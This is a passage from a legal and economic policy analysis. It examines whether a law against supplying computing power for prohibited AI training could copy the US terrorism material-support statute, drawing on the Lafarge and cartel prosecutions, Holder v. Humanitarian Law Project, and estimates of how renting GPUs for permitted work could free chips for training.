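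France prosecuted the executives as well as the company. On April 13, 2026, a Paris court convicted Lafarge of financing terrorism and violating international sanctions. The court put the payments at nearly €5.6 million and counted a third recipient, the Islamist group Ahrar al-Sham. The presiding judge called the arrangement "a genuine commercial partnership" with Islamic State, DW reported. The court fined Lafarge €1.125 million for the financing, the most French law allowed, and ordered the company and four former executives to jointly pay a further €4.57 million for the sanctions violations. It sentenced the former chief executive, Bruno Lafont, to six years in prison and the former deputy managing director, Christian Herrault, to five, and had both men jailed immediately.

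The defendants argued that the armed groups had extorted them. The court rejected this because Lafarge had been free to close the plant once it knew of the groups' demands, and because it had benefited from the deals, including by gaining an advantage over its Turkish competitors.

These convictions are not final. All the defendants appealed on April 28, according to *Jugement Lafarge* (2026), an analysis by the French law firm Gide. Global Cement (2026) reported that Lafont and Herrault left prison under judicial supervision on May 27, after six weeks, and that local press expected the appeal within a few months.

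The French offense, unlike section 2339B, does not require the recipient to be on a list. As Gide explains, the Paris court held that the payer only had to know that the recipients were terrorists, whether or not they were on an international list and whether or not the payer wanted the money used for terrorism. Gide, which advises businesses, finds this definition questionable and complains that it leaves almost nothing of the mental element. The objection has some force, because under the French rule a company must judge for itself what kind of group it is dealing with, whereas under section 2339B it can at least start with a list.

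Lafarge is good evidence that section 2339B applies to an ordinary company acting for profit, and to a foreign company acting abroad. A compute law with the same reach could cover providers outside the United States. However, the case is weak evidence about close cases, because the company pleaded guilty in the United States and its managers had written down what they were doing. It would be much harder to convict a compute provider whose only link to a listed developer was a customer account under an unfamiliar name.

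### The cartel designations

Until 2025, a typical American business had little reason to worry that a customer might belong to a designated terrorist group. On February 20, 2025, the State Department designated eight criminal organizations, including the Sinaloa cartel and the Jalisco New Generation Cartel (CJNG). These groups are much more involved in ordinary commerce than most groups already on the list, so the aftermath is probably the best available guide to how businesses react when a list suddenly covers people they might deal with.

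The list grew quickly, and by summer 2026 it included 20 Latin American and Caribbean criminal groups, according to *Where FTO-Designated Cartels Operate* (2026), an update by the Washington law firm Miller & Chevalier. Five had been added since the end of May, including two Brazilian gangs and an Ecuadorian one, according to Latinvex's reprint of the update (2026). The firm counted at least 56 cases involving alleged material support for designated groups, a figure that combines arrests, guilty pleas, convictions and civil forfeitures. It also counted at least 291 people charged over cartel-related activity of any kind.

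The first person charged under the new designations was Maria Del Rosario Navarro-Sanchez, a Mexican national whom prosecutors accused in May 2025 of supplying grenades to CJNG. She and a co-defendant pleaded guilty in August 2026 to human smuggling and supporting the cartel, according to *2 Mexican nationals plead guilty to human smuggling, supporting designated terrorist organization* (Perez Lara, 2026).

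Two other cases involve American businesses. In May 2025 a grand jury indicted James Jensen and his son Maxwell, who allegedly operated an oil terminal in Rio Hondo, Texas. The Justice Department's *Father and son indicted for providing material support to Mexican cartel* says they conspired to provide CJNG with money and helped bring in about 2,881 shipments of smuggled crude oil. The government is seeking a $300 million judgment. In March 2026 another grand jury indicted Laurence Gray, who owned a licensed gun store in Arizona. According to the Justice Department's *Gun Store Owner Indicted for Conspiracy and Attempting to Provide Material Support* (2026), he tried to supply guns to CJNG in May 2025 and conspired to supply both CJNG and the Sinaloa cartel.

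Gray's case shows how much a designation can simplify a prosecution. Under section 2339B, prosecutors don't face the question *Rosemond* left open about a gun dealer who knows but doesn't care what a buyer will do. If Gray knew the guns were going to a designated cartel, prosecutors don't need to prove anything about what the cartel would do with them.

Both cases are only accusations so far, and in both the government also alleges conduct that was illegal before the designations, such as smuggling or gun trafficking. Neither involves a business accused only of having a cartel as a customer. Prosecutors may eventually bring such a case. In May 2025 the Justice Department made "material support by corporations" to designated groups a priority for its white-collar prosecutors, specifically naming the cartels, according to Law360's *Expect US Enforcers' Cartel Crackdown to Continue* (2026).

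The effects reached banks sooner, and without a trial. Johnston, Mich and Pentinpuro report in *A Year After Designation of Cartels as Terrorists* that orders from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crimes bureau, forced three Mexican banks to cease operations. FinCEN acted under its own powers and did not have to prove a violation of section 2339B. For a bank that depends on dollar transfers, losing access to the American financial system can do more damage than a fine. A smaller compute provider might suffer similar harm if its chip supplier or lender dropped it.

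### Do suppliers refuse lawful customers?

A supplier facing 20 years in prison has an obvious reason to refuse anyone who might turn out to be connected to a listed group. It is hard to say how often this happens, because the published counts for the cartel designations cover charges and sanctions, not lawful customers who can't open an account or get a delivery. Johnston and colleagues warn multinationals about their exposure in Mexico, but they are lawyers and risk consultants who advise companies on this problem, so their warning doesn't show how companies have behaved.

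Better evidence that governments take the risk seriously comes from Yemen. In January 2021, a day before leaving office, President Trump designated the Houthis (Ansarallah), who controlled much of the country. An aid organization could hardly deliver food in Houthi territory without dealing with the group, and neither of section 2339B's exceptions covers food. Within a month President Biden reversed the decision out of concern for aid deliveries during Yemen's civil war, The Washington Times reported. Trump designated the group again in 2025.

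A compute provider would be more tempted to refuse a customer that was hard to check. A supplier that correctly identifies its customer and finds that it isn't on the list is safe from prosecution under section 2339B, whatever rumors it has heard. A list therefore lets providers clear customers in a way that a conduct-based offense does not. The remaining risk is mistaken identity, which might lead providers to turn away foreign startups with obscure owners, resellers who won't name their own customers, or new companies founded by a listed developer's former employees. The provider's profit on the 2,000-GPU lease would be only part of the $3.9 million monthly rent, so even a small chance of prosecution could outweigh it.

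### Features that a compute law could copy

Besides the criminal offense, section 2339B contains several rules about what suppliers must do and what the government may allow. One applies only to financial institutions. A bank that learns it holds funds in which a listed group or its agent has an interest must keep the funds and report them to the Treasury. A bank that knowingly fails to do so faces a civil penalty of $50,000 per violation or twice the amount it should have kept, whichever is greater.

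The duty to hold funds makes sense because money keeps its value in a frozen account, but unused GPU time cannot be saved for later. At the H100 transaction price, keeping 2,000 GPUs idle would cost the provider about $131,500 a day in lost rent and achieve little, since the provider could safely rent them to someone else. The provider could usefully hold any rent the listed developer has paid in advance and any files it has left on the machines, such as training data and saved copies of a partly trained model. A compute law could require the provider to stop the developer's work, preserve the files and prepaid rent, and report them. It would also have to specify that storing the files is not itself an illegal service to the developer.

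A penalty of twice one month's rent would be substantial, about $7.9 million in the example. But the banking duty begins only when the bank "becomes aware" of the funds, so under a similar rule a provider that never checked its customers might never have to report anyone. Drafters who wanted reports would probably need to add a separate duty to check.

Section 2339B also lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop a violation, including one that someone is about to commit. This power has received less attention than the criminal penalties, but it may be the most useful provision to copy. A court could order a provider to cut off access before a training run finished, whereas a prosecution would come after the violation. The provider would also learn whether the law prohibited its service without first risking prison.

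The exceptions would be harder to adapt. The definition of material support excludes medicine and religious materials, which a customs officer can recognize by sight. The natural equivalent for computing would be an exception for inference, so that a listed developer could keep its chatbot online. But the prosecutor would then again have to prove how the customer used the chips, which a designation-based offense is meant to avoid. An exception for particular recipients, such as a hospital that relies on the developer's model, might be easier to enforce if the provider served the hospital directly.

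Section 2339B(j) lets the Secretary of State, with the Attorney General's agreement, approve support in advance, and nobody may then prosecute the supplier for it. This covers only "personnel," "training" and "expert advice or assistance," so it would be of little use to a company renting out GPUs. It also forbids approval of any support "that may be used to carry out terrorist activity." If a compute law copied that condition and replaced terrorist activity with prohibited AI training, officials could almost never approve a GPU lease, because nearly any large group of AI chips may be used for training. A workable version would have to let officials attach conditions to an approval, such as a limit on the number of chips or monitoring of the work.

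### A listed developer that only runs a chatbot

Suppose the developer in the 2,000-GPU example is listed and uses every chip for its chatbot. To convict the provider under an offense modeled on section 2339B, a prosecutor would need the lease, proof that the customer was the listed developer, and proof that the provider knew of the listing or of the developer's earlier prohibited training. An email in which the provider's compliance staff said that the customer's name was on the list would probably be enough to prove knowledge. Records showing that the chips were used only for the chatbot would be no defense, although a judge might consider them at sentencing.

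Several arguments that could help the provider against a charge of aiding and abetting would fail here. The provider could not defend itself by showing that it charged its normal price or treated the developer like any other customer. A sincere belief that renting chips for inference was allowed would also be no defense, because that is a mistake about the law.

The provider's best defense would be that it did not know who the customer was. The listed developer might have signed through a subsidiary with a different name, or rented from a reseller that had rented from the provider. Willful blindness limits this defense. If the sales manager noticed that the customer's engineers all had email addresses at the listed developer, and then told staff to stop asking about the customer's ownership, a jury could reasonably treat the provider as if it had known.

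If the government listed the developer two months into a one-year lease, the first two months would be lawful. Once the provider learned of the listing, continuing to supply the GPUs would be a crime, even under a contract signed earlier. Section 2339B has no grace period, and a provider that obeyed immediately would cut off the chatbot's users without warning. Drafters might therefore want to allow a short period for winding down, perhaps with a ban on supplying any new capacity.

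They would also have to decide whether the offense should cover anyone besides compute providers. Under section 2339B, material support includes money, and Lafarge's payments for raw materials were part of its crime. If a compute law copied that definition, a listed developer's chatbot subscribers, landlord and office cleaners would all be providing material support if they knew of the listing. That breadth may be tolerable for a terrorist group that few Americans deal with, but a popular chatbot could have millions of paying users. An offense limited to supplying computing power would not cover them.

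## Why did the Supreme Court accept that peaceful support can aid terrorism?

Section 2339B sets the same maximum sentence for helping a designated group with lawful work as for helping it prepare an attack. People who wanted to teach peaceful methods to two violent groups challenged this as unconstitutional, and in 2010 six of the Supreme Court's nine justices sided with the government. The majority and the dissenters, whose full opinions appear in Justia's *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), disagreed mainly about how help with one activity comes to benefit another. A crime of supplying computing power to designated developers would raise the same issue about their lawful business.

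### The plaintiffs and their plans

In 1997 the Secretary of State designated 30 foreign terrorist organizations. They included the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), which sought an independent Kurdish state in southeastern Turkey, and the Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam (LTTE), which sought a Tamil state in Sri Lanka. Both groups did political and humanitarian work, but they also killed many people. A State Department official said the PKK's insurgency had killed more than 22,000 people. In 1996 an LTTE truck bomb at the central bank in Colombo killed 100 people and injured more than 1,400.

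The Humanitarian Law Project, a human rights organization, sued in 1998 with its president, Ralph Fertig, a retired administrative law judge. The other plaintiffs were a Tamil doctor and five nonprofits serving Tamils. The plaintiffs wanted to train PKK members to use international law to settle disputes peacefully and to petition the United Nations for relief. They also wanted to advocate politically for Kurds and Tamils. The Tamil plaintiffs had also planned to help the LTTE negotiate peace and claim tsunami aid, but Sri Lanka defeated the group militarily before the Court ruled, and the justices set those plans aside.

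The plaintiffs faced no charges but asked for a ruling in advance. The Court agreed to give one because the threat of prosecution was credible. The government had already charged about 150 people under section 2339B and had not ruled out prosecuting the plaintiffs.

By 2010 the dispute covered only four kinds of support: training, expert advice or assistance, services and personnel. The plaintiffs had also wanted to give money and goods, but an appeals court rejected their claim about money in 2000. The Supreme Court was therefore ruling on teaching and advocacy, which the First Amendment ordinarily protects. A ban on renting out equipment would be easier to defend.

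### No intent requirement

The plaintiffs hoped to win without a constitutional ruling, so they asked the Court to interpret section 2339B so that a person whose support consisted of speech would be guilty only if they intended to further the group's illegal activities. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, refused because the section already specifies the knowledge it requires, which is knowledge of the organization's terrorist designation or its terrorism.

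Roberts also compared section 2339B with the sections on either side of it. Section 2339A and section 2339C, a 2002 law on financing terrorism, both tie the defendant's knowledge or intent to particular unlawful acts. Congress knew how to require such a link, but left it out of section 2339B when it wrote the section in 1996 and again when it clarified the knowledge requirement in 2004. Nothing in the text would justify requiring intent for speech but not for other support.

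Courts would probably apply the same reasoning to a compute law with both a conduct-based and a designation-based offense, and treat any difference between the two mental elements as deliberate. Drafters who wanted to protect providers serving a listed developer's lawful work would have to write that protection into the law, because judges would be unlikely to add it.

### How peaceful help might lead to violence

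The remaining claim was under the First Amendment. The government wanted the fairly lenient test that courts apply to laws regulating conduct. Roberts applied "a more demanding standard" because whether the plaintiffs could talk to the PKK depended on what they said. They could share general knowledge but not teach a specific skill. A ban on renting out GPUs would not depend on anything the provider said, so it would probably not face this tougher standard.

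Roberts treated it as "an empirical question" whether terrorist groups keep support for their lawful activities separate from their terrorism. He concluded that they don't, and that peaceful support can further terrorism in several ways.

The best-known reason is fungibility. Most of the evidence for it came from an affidavit by Kenneth McKune, the State Department official who had given the PKK death toll. McKune wrote that terrorist organizations have no internal "firewalls" to stop their branches from sharing support. He added that there was "reason to believe" they have no financial firewalls between money raised for nonviolent work and money used for attacks. Some groups had spent charitable donations on arms and explosives. Roberts also cited a book about Hamas and a brief by the Anti-Defamation League on how the PKK, the LTTE and Hamas raised funds.

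This evidence covers two processes, diversion and substitution. A group diverts a charitable gift if it spends the gift on explosives. It substitutes the gift for its own money if it spends the gift on charity as promised, then moves its own money from charity to explosives. McKune's affidavit mentioned both, but the majority's example of charitable money buying weapons is diversion. For a supplier whose support is used exactly as intended, substitution is the only relevant kind of fungibility.

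Peaceful support can also make a group look legitimate, which Roberts thought would help it survive, recruit and raise money. He relied on the affidavit and on "common sense" for this. The argument doesn't depend on resources moving from one use to another, so it fits teaching and advocacy better than the fungibility argument does.

The Court also reasoned that support could do harm by straining relations with allies, even if it never contributed to an attack. Turkey, a NATO member, was fighting the PKK, and Roberts expected it to "react sharply" to Americans helping the group, however peaceful the help. McKune's affidavit supported this reasoning, as did a congressional finding that fighting terrorism requires international cooperation.

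Finally, the PKK might misuse what it learned. It could negotiate to buy time while it prepared new attacks. Roberts cited a history of the PKK that described how it had suspended its armed struggle and later returned to violence. Lessons in petitioning the United Nations for relief might help the group get money. McKune also reported that the UN refugee agency had to close a Kurdish refugee camp in northern Iraq because the PKK had taken control of it. Roberts added that if training adversaries in dispute resolution could only do good, Congress could not have stopped Americans from giving it to Japan's government during World War II.

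### Who judges the facts

The majority asked for little proof of any of this. McKune had stated the executive branch's view that any material support was "highly likely" to end up benefiting a group's terrorist functions. Congress had reached a similar conclusion in its 1996 finding about groups "tainted by their criminal conduct." The same act repealed the exception for humanitarian assistance, which Roberts took as a sign that Congress had considered the plaintiffs' view and rejected it.

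Roberts held that the government's factual judgments deserved deference because courts have little expertise in national security, information about terrorist groups is hard to get, and conclusions often have to rest on "informed judgment rather than concrete evidence." He did not defer to the government about what the First Amendment means.

He also credited Congress with restraint. The law covers a limited number of foreign groups, which can challenge their designations in court. It makes limited exceptions and does not ban independent advocacy. Courts would have less reason to defer to Congress on a compute law with a very long list or no way to challenge a listing.

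### The "equal sum"

The fungibility argument predates the case, since the House committee wrote of freeing "an equal sum" for terrorism in its 1995 report on the bill that became the 1996 act. But the full passage, which Doyle quotes, is more qualified than that phrase suggests. When it discusses support for a group's subgroups, it refers to those that "draw significant funding from the main organization's treasury." If the main organization was paying nothing for a clinic, a gift to the clinic would not free any of the organization's money for weapons. Section 2339B has no such qualification for support given to the designated organization itself.

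The federal appeals judge Richard Posner (2008) illustrated the argument with numbers in *Boim v. Holy Land Foundation for Relief and Development*. In his example, Hamas, the Palestinian group, budgets $2 million for terrorism and $2 million for social services, and a donor gives it $100,000 for the services. Hamas could spend the gift on services and move $100,000 of its own money from services to terrorism. The second row of the table below shows this case, and the last two rows show other choices Hamas could make with the same gift.

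| Hamas's choice | Terrorism budget | Social services budget |
|---|---|---|
| No donation | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Moves $100,000 of its own money to terrorism | $2,100,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Moves $50,000 of its own money to terrorism | $2,050,000 | $2,050,000 |
| Moves nothing | $2,000,000 | $2,100,000 |

The House committee's "equal sum" is therefore the most that the gift can free, and the actual amount may be as low as zero. The gift also can't free more than Hamas was already spending on social services. If the donor gave $3 million for them, Hamas could withdraw only the $2 million it had been spending. Posner's claim that nothing *prevents* the transfer is weaker than the committee's claim that the transfer happens, and much easier to defend.

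### Donors to Hamas's social services

*Boim* arose from the murder of David Boim, an American-Israeli teenager shot by two gunmen at a bus stop near Jerusalem in 1996. His parents sued three US organizations and Muhammad Salah for funding Hamas, under a law that gives American victims of international terrorism triple damages. A jury set the damages at $52 million before tripling. In 2008 the full appeals court upheld the judgment against two of the organizations and sent the case against the third, the Holy Land Foundation, back to the trial court. It ruled for Salah because he had been in Israeli custody from before section 2339A became law until after the murder.

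Posner's second reason for holding donors liable was that a gift to Hamas's social services could support terrorism even if it freed no money for other uses. Those services helped the families of dead and captured fighters, gave fighters more to lose by defecting, and made the group more popular.

Posner also relaxed the usual rule that a plaintiff must prove the defendant caused the injury. He reasoned that if a hundred donors each knowingly gave $1,000 to a terrorist group, all would be liable for a killing, even though no single gift could have paid for it. He compared the donors to an Oklahoma student who handed erasers back to the classmates throwing them and was liable when one hit a girl in the eye. Judge Ilana Rovner, who dissented in part, objected that the majority had eliminated the causation requirement altogether. She pointed out that an earlier panel had identified several ways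 the Boims might have proved a link between the donations and the murder.

When *Boim* was decided, the damages law did not mention people who help terrorists, so Posner reasoned that the donors had violated section 2339A. All the defendants except Salah had supported only Hamas's social services, but Posner held that this made no difference, because anyone who knowingly funds the peaceful side of a terrorist group is knowingly contributing to its terrorism. If a court applied that reasoning to a compute law modeled on section 2339A, a provider that leased GPUs only for a chatbot could be guilty because it knew that the developer was carrying out prohibited training elsewhere. In practice, this conduct-based offense would work much like a designation-based one, but without a list of designated developers.

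A criminal court might well refuse to go that far. *Boim* was a civil case, and Posner accepted recklessness as a sufficient state of mind. Two years later the Supreme Court emphasized that sections 2339A and 2339B have different mental elements. According to Doyle, Congress amended the damages law in 2016 to cover aiding and abetting expressly, which gave later victims a more direct way to sue. Drafters could avoid the problem by requiring the provider to know that the computing power it supplies will itself be used for the prohibited run.

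### Breyer's dissent

Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Sonia Sotomayor, agreed that the government has a compelling interest in denying terrorists money and other fungible resources. But he did not see how teaching the PKK to petition the United Nations would free anything it could use in an attack. A free lesson in human rights law saves a group money only if the group would otherwise have paid for one. The government had offered no evidence on this point, and the House report and McKune's affidavit were mostly about funds and goods.

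Breyer thought the legitimacy argument would justify banning too much speech. Almost any speech on a group's behalf makes it look more legitimate, and independent praise probably does so more than coordinated teaching, yet the government accepted that independent advocacy was legal. Breyer saw "no natural stopping place" for the argument. Roberts replied that Congress had set a limit by banning only support that people coordinate with the group or give under its direction. That limit is clear enough, but it doesn't answer Breyer's point that the limit has little to do with how much legitimacy a group gains.

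The dissenters also thought the majority had misread the plans, because the "relief" that the PKK would learn to request was recognition under the Geneva Conventions, not money. Breyer said arguments that the PKK might use negotiations to buy time "stretch the concept of 'fungibility' beyond constitutional limits."

Breyer would have read section 2339B to cover speech and association only if the defendant knew or intended that they would assist the group's terrorism. To prove knowledge, the prosecutor would have to show that the defendant knew the support was significantly likely to assist terrorism, or was willfully blind to that likelihood. Breyer based this reading on the word "material," which can mean "of real importance." Roberts answered that it would require the same state of mind that Congress had written into section 2339A and left out of section 2339B.

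Breyer's dissent would give a compute provider little help. He contrasted advocacy with fungible support such as "donations of money, food, or computer training," and later mentioned computer programming as a service that a group could divert to terrorism or that could free up money for it. By "computer training" he meant teaching people, not training AI models, and he didn't explain why it was fungible. These passing examples don't settle whether GPU-hours are fungible, but renting out chips has more in common with programming than with teaching human rights law. Breyer was also willing to presume that some kinds of support, including money, lodging and "property," help a group's terrorism, so proving the support would normally be enough to convict.

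### Critics and replies

Marjorie Heins's *The Supreme Court and Political Speech in the 21st Century* (2013) compares the decision with the Court's treatment of suspected communists. In the early 1950s the justices often required that a person know about an organization's unlawful aims, but Heins argues that this did nothing to stop the purges. The Court imposed real limits only in 1961, when *Scales v. United States* required prosecutors to prove that a Communist Party member specifically intended to advance the party's illegal purposes. Roberts distinguished *Scales* because it concerned membership, which section 2339B allows. Heins calls the distinction between membership and support "meaningless."

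For a business the distinction does seem meaningful, since a company can easily tell whether it is supplying a customer. A knowledge requirement protects people who don't know what kind of group they are dealing with, but not those who know and want to help only with the group's lawful work. A provider that runs a listed developer's chatbot would be in the latter position.

The Court had little evidence on whether peaceful support frees resources for terrorism. According to a summary by the Charity & Security Network, the law professor Wadie Said finds it "troubling" that the majority supported the idea of tainted organizations with only an affidavit, a book by a former Treasury official and an outside group's brief. This criticism is slightly unfair, because Roberts also cited the history of the PKK and the findings of Congress. But the history concerned negotiations, and Congress stated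 its conclusion without showing how any group's budget worked.

Roberts replied that demanding specific proof would be "dangerous" when the groups are secretive and the aim is to prevent attacks. Posner gave a practical reason for not requiring intent. If good intentions were a defense, only donors "foolish enough" to admit bad ones would be liable. Courts would usually have to infer intent from a donor's political statements, which would create its own free-speech problem.

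The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2021), a Washington think tank, argued in a Supreme Court brief that all three branches of government agree that funding a terrorist group's charity means funding its terrorism. The branches do agree, but this is weaker evidence than three independent judgments would be, because the Supreme Court reached its view partly by deferring to the other two branches.

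Courts can more easily justify deferring to the government about an armed group that hides its accounts than about a company that keeps books and leaves records of its computing use. If Congress found that support for AI developers is fungible, a court could reasonably ask for better evidence than the Supreme Court had in 2010.

### What the Court left open

Roberts limited the ruling to the support that these plaintiffs wanted to give to foreign terrorist groups. He said that other applications of the law to speech might be unconstitutional. The Court did not decide how much coordination turns advocacy into an illegal service, because the plaintiffs had described their advocacy plans only in general terms. According to Breyer, the government claimed at oral argument that a lawyer hired by a designated group would break the law by filing a brief for it at the United Nations.

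The ruling did not cover independent advocacy. Roberts wrote that the Court "in no way" suggested Congress could restrict it, even if the government showed that such advocacy benefited terrorists. A compute law with the same limit would leave people free to argue publicly that a listed developer should be allowed to train its models.

The Court also did not suggest that Congress could extend the same ban to support for domestic organizations. That matters for computing because several leading AI developers are American. The reservation appears in a discussion of speech, so it might not protect a company that rents out chips. But some of the majority's reasons would be weaker if the listed developer were American. Leasing GPUs to it would probably not offend an ally unless the training broke an international agreement. Courts would also have less reason to defer to the government's expertise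 in foreign affairs. The government would have to rely more on showing that renting chips for lawful work helps the developer do prohibited training.

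## Does renting GPUs for permitted work free capacity for prohibited training?

In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, Chief Justice Roberts wrote that supporting a terrorist group "frees up other resources within the organization" for violence. The same claim about computing power is easier to test because GPU-hours can be counted, and both the provider and the developer normally record them.

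Renting GPUs to a developer for permitted work can free capacity for prohibited training if the developer also owns chips. For example, a developer that runs a chatbot on its own chips can move the chatbot to the rented ones and use its own for the prohibited training. It would still be complying with the rental condition, because the rented chips would run only permitted work.

### How much capacity a lease can free

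Let S be the number of rented GPU-hours, all confined to permitted work. Let B be the permitted work that the developer now runs on its own chips, also in GPU-hours, and let u be the share of the freed chips that are suitable for training. If the developer moves all the work it can, then:

freed training capacity = u × min(S, B)

Here min(S, B) means the smaller of S and B. The developer can't move more work than the rented chips can handle, or more than it has.

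Suppose a developer owns about 13,900 GPUs, which provide 10 million GPU-hours a month running around the clock. It uses 6 million of those hours for permitted work and 4 million for prohibited training.

| What the developer does | Freed for training | Prohibited training per month |
|---|---|---|
| Rents nothing | 0 | 4 million |
| Rents 3 million and moves that much permitted work, with u = 1 | 3 million | 7 million |
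| Does the same, with u = ½ | 1.5 million | 5.5 million |
| Rents 3 million only to serve new customers | 0 | 4 million |
| Rents 8 million and moves all its permitted work, with u = 1 | 6 million | 10 million |

If the prohibited training run needs 28 million GPU-hours, it takes seven months at 4 million a month and four months at 7 million. Renting GPUs only for permitted work could therefore let the developer finish the run three months sooner. However much it rents for that work, though, prohibited training can't use more than the 10 million GPU-hours a month that the developer's own GPUs provide.

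The House committee's claim that support frees "an equal sum" is true here only if u is 1, the developer has enough permitted work to fill the chips it rents, and it wants to use the freed chips for the prohibited training run. A developer with a popular chatbot might instead use them to make the chatbot faster.

The lease's effect also depends on what the developer would have done without it. The developer could have raised prohibited training to 7 million GPU-hours by shutting down half of its permitted work. If it would have done so, the lease keeps the chatbot running but adds nothing to the prohibited run. An outsider can't easily tell whether a developer would have made that choice, so fungibility would be hard to prove in a particular case even with perfect records. That is a fairly good reason for a legislature to adopt a general presumption of fungibility, as Congress did for terrorist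 groups.

### Gifts and sales

The typical case in the fungibility debate is a gift. If a provider gave the developer 3 million GPU-hours, worth $8.2 million at the H100 transaction price, the developer could move its chatbot and still have all its money. A provider that sells the same hours takes $8.2 million in exchange. If anyone with money could rent chips for the prohibited run, the developer could have spent that $8.2 million on 3 million GPU-hours of training directly. The lease for permitted work would then have given it nothing that it couldn't already buy. (A discount is a partial gift: a dollar off each GPU-hour leaves the developer $3 million better off.)

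A sale at the market price therefore frees capacity for prohibited training mainly when compute is rationed and the developer can't get what it needs with money alone. Roberts cited a similar case, *Regan v. Wald* (1984), although he didn't discuss this point. In that case the Court upheld restrictions on travel to Cuba that were meant to reduce its supply of hard currency. Tourists got hotel rooms and meals for their money, but the exchange still helped Cuba because it was short of dollars and had plenty of hotel rooms.

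Market shortages of compute come and go, but the compute offense would itself ration compute by law. If providers refuse to sell GPU-hours for prohibited training, a rich developer can't buy them openly for that purpose. It can still buy GPU-hours to run a chatbot and use its own chips that this frees for the prohibited training. The better a conduct-based offense worked, the more attractive this swap would become, because it would be one of the few remaining ways to turn money into prohibited training. Buying more chips is another, unless the law restricts that too.

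The formula leaves out the money that permitted work earns. Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), an article about the company's IPO prospectus. At that ratio, 3 million rented GPU-hours costing $8.2 million would bring in about $17 million, before salaries and other expenses. A lease that only serves new customers frees no chips, but it may help to pay for the prohibited training run. Because money is fungible, the same argument applies equally to the developer's landlord and to anyone who pays for the chatbot.

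### How much permitted work developers have

For the biggest developers, B could be large. In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the research organization Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development (R&D), which includes training. In 2024, R&D took a larger share, at about $5 billion, while Epoch AI put inference at $1.8 billion.

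Anthropic spends more on compute for developing models than for serving customers. Epoch AI calculated from press reports of the company's finances that it spent about $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. Its prospectus shows a similar pattern for the first half of 2026, when most of its $8.9 billion compute bill went to R&D and less than a third went to serving customers (Downing 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*).

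These figures put a rough ceiling on what substitution could do. Suppose a law banned all training, and a developer with Anthropic's 2025 budget moved all the work of serving its customers to rented chips. Its training capacity would rise by about two thirds. A developer with OpenAI's even split could double its training capacity. Both results assume that u is 1 and that the developer can rent as much compute as it uses to serve customers. A single lease of 2,000 H100s would hardly matter to a company of Anthropic's size, since it equals less than 0.2% of the 1.19 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI gave as its median estimate for Anthropic at the end of 2025. But if a developer owned only 2,000 chips and used them all for a chatbot, the same lease could free all of them for a prohibited training run.

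A real law would probably ban only some training, which makes B larger. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated the share of three developers' R&D compute spending that went to the final training runs of released models. The share was 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, the last two being much smaller Chinese companies. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. If a law had prohibited only OpenAI's final runs in 2024, more than 90% of the company's R&D compute spending would have gone to permitted work.

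A developer with a lot of permitted work could make use of nearly any GPU lease, but it could also make room for a prohibited run without one by postponing some experiments. The lease would then spare it a delay in its other research and might not affect the run at all.

### Is compute scarce?

For most of 2026 the answer was yes, at least for the leading developers. In its prospectus, Anthropic calls the market for compute "intensely competitive." It also warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which rent it chips, might "prioritize their own compute needs," as Forlini reports. That would be rationing in the strict sense, because a supplier that needs its chips for its own products might refuse to rent them out at any ordinary price. An amended filing shows that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in one quarter on relatively expensive short-term compute, which it buys when demand exceeds its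 long-term capacity, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

The market changed quickly in late November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply." Prices in multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's best chips had fallen 30% to 40% within weeks, according to *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), a Chinese summary of that reporting by the financial news service Cailian Press (财联社). The summary attributes the fall partly to new US export controls, which left a short-term surplus of chips in the American market. It also mentions higher financing costs and data center construction delays, which reduced demand. *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) notes that Anthropic was handing chips back.

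Brokers told The Information that AI startups had rented more servers than they needed and were quietly looking for others to take them (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*). *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one well-known startup was reselling compute although its main business brought in tens of millions of dollars a month.

If Congress had found in September 2026 that compute was so scarce that any lease would free capacity for training, the finding would have looked doubtful by December, and a court that deferred to it would have been relying on outdated market conditions. Legal rationing is a stronger basis for the argument because it doesn't depend on prices. Under a conduct-based offense, a surplus would make substitution easier, since the developer could cheaply rent chips for its chatbot and free others for training.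 But each provider's lease would matter less, because the developer could rent from many others instead. A designation-based offense would bind every provider at once, so a surplus would not help a listed developer unless some provider broke the law.

A good deal of compute is also outside the leading companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that all the leading developers together probably used less than half.

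### Moving the work and reusing the chips

Renting GPUs frees capacity only if the developer can move its permitted work onto them. Anthropic evidently can. According to Forlini, it has built software that assigns work to different kinds of chips at different cloud companies, including chips made by Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. The prospectus says this took "years of significant investment," so a small developer may have nothing like it. Moving a chatbot between two sets of Nvidia chips is presumably much easier than moving it from Nvidia's chips to Google's.

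The freed chips must then be useful for training, which u measures. Chips that serve a chatbot can sit in small groups in several cities, close to the users. A large training run usually needs thousands of chips with very fast connections, because the chips constantly exchange results. Providers rent out small and large clusters as different products. SpaceX recently cut the price of small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from about $15 per GPU-hour to between $10 and $12. Elon Musk confirmed the cut but said that prices for large training clusters were still rising, according to Cailian Press. Musk runs the company renting out the clusters, so he has an interest in saying this. If he is right, though, small clusters are a poor substitute for large ones, and u is well below 1 for many chips that now serve customers.

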